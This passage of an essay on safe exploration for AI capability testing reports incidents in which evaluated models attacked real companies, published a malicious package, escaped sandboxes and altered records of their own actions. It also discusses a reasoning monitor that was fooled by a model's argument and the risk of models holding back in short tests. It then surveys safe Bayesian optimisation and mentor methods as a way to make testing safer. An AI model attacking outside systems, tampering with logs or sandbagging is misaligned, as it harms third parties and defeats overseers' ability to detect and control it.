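OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. In the four incidents described earlier, a misconfiguration had left the models with internet access, so they did not have to break out as OpenAI's had.

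Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of its data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. It stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
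- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Hugging Face detected its intruders, but the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything, so a tester cannot count on victims to detect an intrusion.

Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompts had told the models they had no internet access. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew its stronger claims about what the models had believed. It re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the model's transcript, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model's behaviour did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated test with a similar misconfiguration, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time,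 compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Its results with new monitors also suggest that monitoring may not solve the problem. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but another new set, which reviews written reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's attack because it accepted the model's argument that none of the systems were real. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

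Meta followed on 5 August, disclosing that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta, identifying the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioning how the company decides to reduce safeguards during tests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company. Fortune (2026) placed the case in "a string of similar admissions" by leading AI developers.

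Irregular had also built the evaluations in all four of Anthropic's incidents. If several developers rely on one supplier's isolation, a single mistake can make tests unsafe at all of them, and a clean record at one company is weaker evidence for another than it seems. However, METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

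### Which premises better practice can restore

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, shut down the research model and paused part of its training of new models. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI also made lasting changes to how it tests.

The biggest improvement is to premise 4. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, much as SafeOpt does not allow a query until it has been certified safe.

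Responding within an hour would probably have been quick enough in July, because the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Faster agents would leave less time to respond, and OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

Better engineering also strengthens premise 1. OpenAI removed the package service from this test environment, added a second, independent layer of network controls, and is using its own models to look for weaknesses. These steps make a short isolated run a more credible seed, although the new controls may also have unknown flaws.

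On premise 2, OpenAI is drawing up severity levels for warning signs such as attempts to cross a boundary or make unauthorized contact with other agents. If evaluators recorded these levels for every run, they would have something close to a graded safety function, separate from the benchmark score.

Premise 5 is harder to restore. Stronger separation can stop one run from affecting another, and OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stop when a task is broken. But every round of training produces a new model, whose behaviour the testers have to measure again.

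Premise 3 requires a limit on how much more dangerous a test becomes with more agents or longer reasoning, and none of these changes supplies one. Evaluators could start to estimate this limit by running a few agents on solvable tasks, then increasing one condition at a time and counting attempts to cross a boundary. OpenAI already has some of these measurements in its figures on reasoning effort and use of the message board, but they come from a model it has shut down, running in an environment it has since rebuilt.

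## Irreversible failure and the risk the guarantees leave

Premise 6 is that the remaining chance of failure is acceptable. Judging this takes more than the failure probability δ that SafeOpt's user picks before starting, because δ covers only part of the risk, and whether any given probability is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure would do.

### What δ leaves out

In SafeOpt's proof, δ accounts only for unlucky noise, not for false assumptions. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, state a version of the theorem for readings without noise. In this version, SafeOpt never makes an unsafe query if the bound on the RKHS norm is correct, so the guarantee does not need δ.

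To get the total risk, evaluators have to include the chance that their assumptions are false:

total risk = P(assumptions hold) × δ + P(assumptions fail) × P(violation if they fail)

Suppose δ is 1% and the evaluators are 90% confident in their assumptions. For the probability of failure if the assumptions are wrong, they could use the 13.4% failure rate that Fiedler and colleagues measured when they set the norm bound too low. The total risk is then 0.9% + 1.34%, or about 2.2%, and more than half of it comes from the chance that the assumptions are wrong. Cutting δ to 0.1% would lower the total only to about 1.4%, and no choice of δ could bring it below 1.34%.

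The 13.4% was the worst case in that experiment. The average was below 1%, and at that rate false assumptions would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the total risk. But only the norm bound was wrong in that experiment. AI evaluators might underestimate how fast danger grows, rely on a monitor with a blind spot and overlook an exit in the same test. If they were only 50% confident in their assumptions, and false assumptions led to a violation half the time, the total risk of a violation would be 25.5%, with δ contributing very little of it.

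Risk also accumulates because developers test many models. If 20 independent explorations each had a 2.2% risk of a violation, the risk of at least one would be about 36%.

### Accepting a fixed rate of violations

Zhang and colleagues propose SAFE-BOCP, a method that makes no assumption about how smooth the safety function is. In exchange, the user accepts that a chosen share α of the queries may be unsafe. The method uses *online conformal prediction*, which widens or narrows its intervals according to how often they have recently led to mistakes.

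SAFE-BOCP keeps a running score of excess violations. After each query, the score changes to

new score = old score + η (e − a)

where e is 1 if the query was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, a is a target rate slightly below α, and η sets the size of the adjustment. A higher score gives wider intervals and so a smaller safe set. If the score reaches 1, the intervals become infinitely wide and the algorithm may query only the seed set until the score falls again.

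Suppose the user plans 50 queries, accepts a 30% violation rate, sets η to 2 and starts the score at 0. The method's formula then gives a target rate a of about 27.6%. A violation on the first query raises the score to 1.45, which sends the algorithm back to the seed set. One safe query there lowers the score to 0.90, and the interval then extends 1.6 standard deviations either side of the best guess. Another safe query lowers the score to 0.35 and narrows the interval to less than half a standard deviation either side, so the algorithm is soon trying riskier queries again. At most 15 of the 50 queries can be unsafe, whatever the function is.

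Zhang and colleagues tested this with a kernel that did not fit the function. SafeOpt, which is designed to avoid all violations, exceeded a 30% violation rate for much of the run. SAFE-BOCP stayed within 30% throughout and found a slightly better solution, reaching 97.5% of the best possible value compared with SafeOpt's 94.5%.

The method still requires a seed set and, after every query, a report of whether a violation occurred. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) adapts it to cases where nobody can observe violations directly. In the paper's example of a blood-pressure drug trial, a treatment counts as unsafe if the patient does noticeably worse than they would have on the standard drug. Nobody can observe that alternative outcome for the same patient, so the method estimates it. It also lowers the target rate to allow for violations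 that the estimate misses. AI evaluators could make a similar allowance for harm that their monitors miss.

In this trial, the researchers would accept violations 1% of the time. That is reasonable because a patient whose blood pressure falls too little can go back to the standard drug. It is also reasonable when a violation leaves a patient sore or means that someone has to pick up a robot and restart it.

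The method doesn't suit a harm that ends the process, because it becomes cautious only after violations have occurred. A violation rate is also an average over a run, which a single such harm could cut short. The proof also needs the target a to be positive, which is possible only if α allows more than one violation over the whole run. A user who plans 50 queries therefore has to accept a violation rate above 2%.

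### Why a learner cannot avoid every trap alone

A *trap* is a state from which the learner can never recover. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. An agent has two actions. In one world, action A earns a point every time, and action B leads to a state where the agent earns nothing forever. In another world, the actions are swapped. The agent doesn't know which world it is in and can find out only by acting, so any rule for its first move does badly in at least one of the worlds. More data would not help, because the first informative observation may come from inside the trap.

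Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general result. They call an agent *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This is a fairly weak standard, since an agent in a trap meets it by doing as well as the trap allows. Even so, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose any further opportunity to be destroyed, which they count as being incapacitated.

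The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent gives up on some course of action after n attempts.
2. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more attempt leads to the maximum reward forever.
3. An agent that has to do well in every possible world cannot ignore this one. It therefore has to keep trying every course of action, without end.
4. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and the chance keeps falling towards zero.

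The theorem assumes that the real world offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, a question he never settled because he never tried it.

SafeOpt avoids this result because its prior knowledge, the seed set and the smoothness bound, lets it reject some queries without trying them, and because it searches only for the best point in the reachable set instead of trying to learn everything. AI evaluators can do the same, but only if they are willing to leave some questions about a model unanswered.

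### Asking a mentor

Kosoy's solution lets the agent hand a decision to an adviser. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the adviser might have taken that action. Otherwise the adviser acts and the agent watches.

The proof assumes that the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions are finite, and that the adviser never enters a trap and at least occasionally takes the best action. Under these conditions, the agent loses little compared with an optimal agent and asks for help less often over time. If its planning horizon is 16 times longer, the bound on its average loss halves, while the number of requests only about doubles.

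Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many possible situations. They score the agent by its chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe, because even an average risk of 0.1% per step makes a catastrophe almost certain over 10,000 steps.

Their general result is that if the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of its steps, its worst-case chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100% as the run gets longer, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. This happens because the agent keeps meeting situations that the mentor's earlier advice doesn't cover.

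The paper also proves that, under two main conditions, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help fall to zero as the run gets longer. First, the mentor's way of choosing actions must belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. Second, advice for one situation must work nearly as well in similar ones, with a loss of at most L times the distance between them. The agent follows what it has learned if it has seen the mentor take the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. The second condition is a form of premise 3, although the agent does not need to know L.

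These improvements can be extremely slow. Taking the bounds at face value, without their constants and logarithms, gives the following for a run of a million steps:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Requests for help | Extra chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 10 | about 720,000 | 52% |

A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards and never get a reset. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use because it needs to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which amounts to solving a major open problem in machine learning.

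Cohen and colleagues tested a similar idea in simulation. Their agent, Mentee, asks a mentor for help more often when it expects to learn more from that help. On a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps, Mentee earned more reward than three asymptotically optimal agents and more than the mentor, which avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of its steps. The mentor makes Mentee's exploration safe, but Mentee can still enter a trap when it wrongly estimates that an action is best.

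### Who could be the mentor for a near-threshold model?

A human expert could take over whenever an agent was about to do something unfamiliar, as a security specialist might in a hacking test. But the result would then partly reflect the expert's skill, and the evaluators want to know what the model can do by itself.

The expert could instead approve or reject the model's proposed actions. This keeps more of the test intact, but the expert must be able to recognize dangerous actions as well as avoid taking them. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are too complex or unfamiliar to think of, and may fail to recognize such a sequence when an agent begins one. OpenAI's on-call staff likewise missed the danger when they let a run continue after the June 2026 alert. Thousands of agents working for days would also produce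 far more decisions than a few experts could review.

An older AI model could review far more. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an agent people already trust could serve as the mentor, even if it is less capable than the learner. In hacking tests, however, the older model would have to recognize attacks it could not have devised.

Evaluators may also want a mentor to tell them which test is safe to run next. The second developer to reach a given level of capability could ask the first, if the first was willing to share its records. This might prevent many accidents at companies that are catching up, but it wouldn't help the first developer.

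Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If an application has no such mentor, they write, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

### Bounding harm when several theories are plausible

Evaluators without a mentor can still reason from their own uncertainty. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories about the world, one of which is true. Evaluators who always used the highest estimate of harm from any of these theories would never underestimate the danger, but one far-fetched theory could make their estimate much too high. The method therefore drops theories that the data have made implausible.

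A theory stays on the list if its probability, given the data, is at least a fraction q of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. The bound is the highest chance of harm that any theory on the list predicts. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds this bound if q is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial probability.

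Suppose evaluators are considering a longer test and have three theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The isolation is sound | 70% | 0.1% |
| It has a flaw that the agent might find | 25% | 2% |
| The agent already knows a way out | 5% | 60% |

The probability-weighted average prediction is 3.6%. If each theory started at one third and δ is 5%, q has to be below 1.7%, so all three theories stay on the list and the bound is 60%. Evaluators who accept at most a 2% chance of harm would first have to find evidence that lowered the third theory's probability below about 1.7%.

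This method doesn't require similar tests to have similar results. But the true theory must be among those considered, so the bound doesn't cover an escape route that nobody imagined. The evaluators also need evidence that distinguishes the theories and is safe to collect, and there may not be any.

Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a reward was too high. With a low q, the method rejected almost every action, so it caused few explosions but earned little reward. With q close to 1, explosions were frequent. Even a version that knew the true chance of harm caused many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% chance of harm, since a 10% chance at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

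The paper also considers what happens if the record of harm fails. While the record is accurate, "harm occurred" and "the record shows harm" fit the data equally well, so no amount of data can favour the first. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI system could count tampering with the record as a harm and try to avoid even its first instance. Evaluators would need something similar, because some of the agents in the July incident altered records of their own actions.

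### When expansion stalls before the answer

In the four-barrier example, the search stops at 64 hours with one barrier intact. The evaluators may still need to know whether the agent could break out in 128 hours. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it could, and that one 128-hour test would show whether it can.

| Choice | If the agent can break out (10%) | If it cannot (90%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
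| Run the uncertified test | It breaks out during the test | The evaluators learn that longer runs are safe |
| Skip the test and limit all runs to 64 hours | No breakout | The developer gives up longer runs for nothing |
| Skip the test and allow longer runs | It breaks out in ordinary use | No harm |

The last row gives the best argument for running the test. If customers will run the model for 128 hours anyway, the first such run will be an uncertified test, and it is better to do it in a sandbox, with monitors on and staff ready to stop it. The same applies if someone has already stolen the model or the developer intends to publish its weights. Limiting every model on suspicion would also be expensive.

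The first argument against the test comes from the middle row. A developer that can enforce the 64-hour limit does not need the test's answer to be safe. On these figures, testing is better than the limit only if a breakout would be less than nine times as bad as a needless limit. If the chance of a breakout were 1%, the multiple would be 99. Testing could easily be better if a breakout would only force someone to rebuild a few servers, but not if it would leave copies of the model running where nobody could stop them. The estimates also come from a developer that wants to sell longer runs, while much of the harm would fall on people who had no say. Even one run without a breakout would not settle the matter, because a second might end differently.

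Cohen and colleagues give an example in which it is rational to leave a question open. One action always earns half a point. Another earns nothing until an unknown date and one point from then on, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.59 against 0.50. After it has failed at step 100, the chance that it will never earn anything is 102 in 103, and a sensible agent stops trying. The agent may miss a better outcome, but Cohen and colleagues still consider stopping reasonable.

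If the harm would be irreversible, the developer should accept the limit and treat the model as if it could break out. The developer can also try to make the longer test certifiable. In the example, a fifth barrier would leave two intact after 64 hours, enough to certify a 128-hour run. This works only if the new barrier doesn't share a weakness with the others and each doubling of the test's length still breaks at most one barrier.

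### Parts of the method that evaluators can still use

Evaluators who cannot support all six premises can still borrow some of SafeOpt's habits.

**Evaluators could set the threshold at an early sign that people can recover from.** They could require three intact barriers instead of one, so that a violation would be a near miss with up to two barriers still holding. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues suggest something similar as future work on learning without a mentor. They note that a person who survives serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food, but their current model doesn't include this kind of learning. If violations are recoverable, a method like SAFE-BOCP also becomes a sensible choice. But in the example, the search would stop at eight hours instead of 64, so the evaluators would learn a good deal less.

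This practice makes premise 6 much easier to meet, but it still needs a safe start, a measurable sign and monitors that detect it. The sign also has to appear before the harm, which is a weaker form of premise 3. If one password opens all four barriers, there will be no near miss to warn of the harm.

**Evaluators can enlarge one condition at a time.** If they double the run length and keep the number of agents fixed, they can tell what caused any change in the margin. They still need the first run to be safe, the readings to be accurate and the model to stay the same between tests (premises 1, 4 and 5), and they still need premise 3. Safe results from doubling each condition separately do not show that doubling both is safe, because some dangers arise only from the combination.

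Evaluators should have a tested way to stop a run, much as SafeMDP requires a rover to have a safe way back before it moves on. They can test it by raising a false alarm during a harmless run and measuring how long it takes to halt every agent. If halting takes 20 minutes, it can prevent only harm that takes longer than that to become permanent. The safeguard depends mostly on premise 4, because somebody or something has to notice the danger in time, and on the agents not interfering with the stop. Stopping a run also can't retrieve a copy of the model that has already left the test environment.

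**Treating a shrinking margin as a reason to halt** is the least demanding of the four practices. Evaluators can see without a Lipschitz constant that an agent has broken two barriers where last month's agent broke none, and they can decide in advance how large a drop in the margin will stop the tests. They need a margin they can measure (premise 2) and monitors that detect when it falls (premise 4). The practice also relies on part of premise 5, because a model that holds back in short tests can keep the measured margin steady while the real one shrinks.
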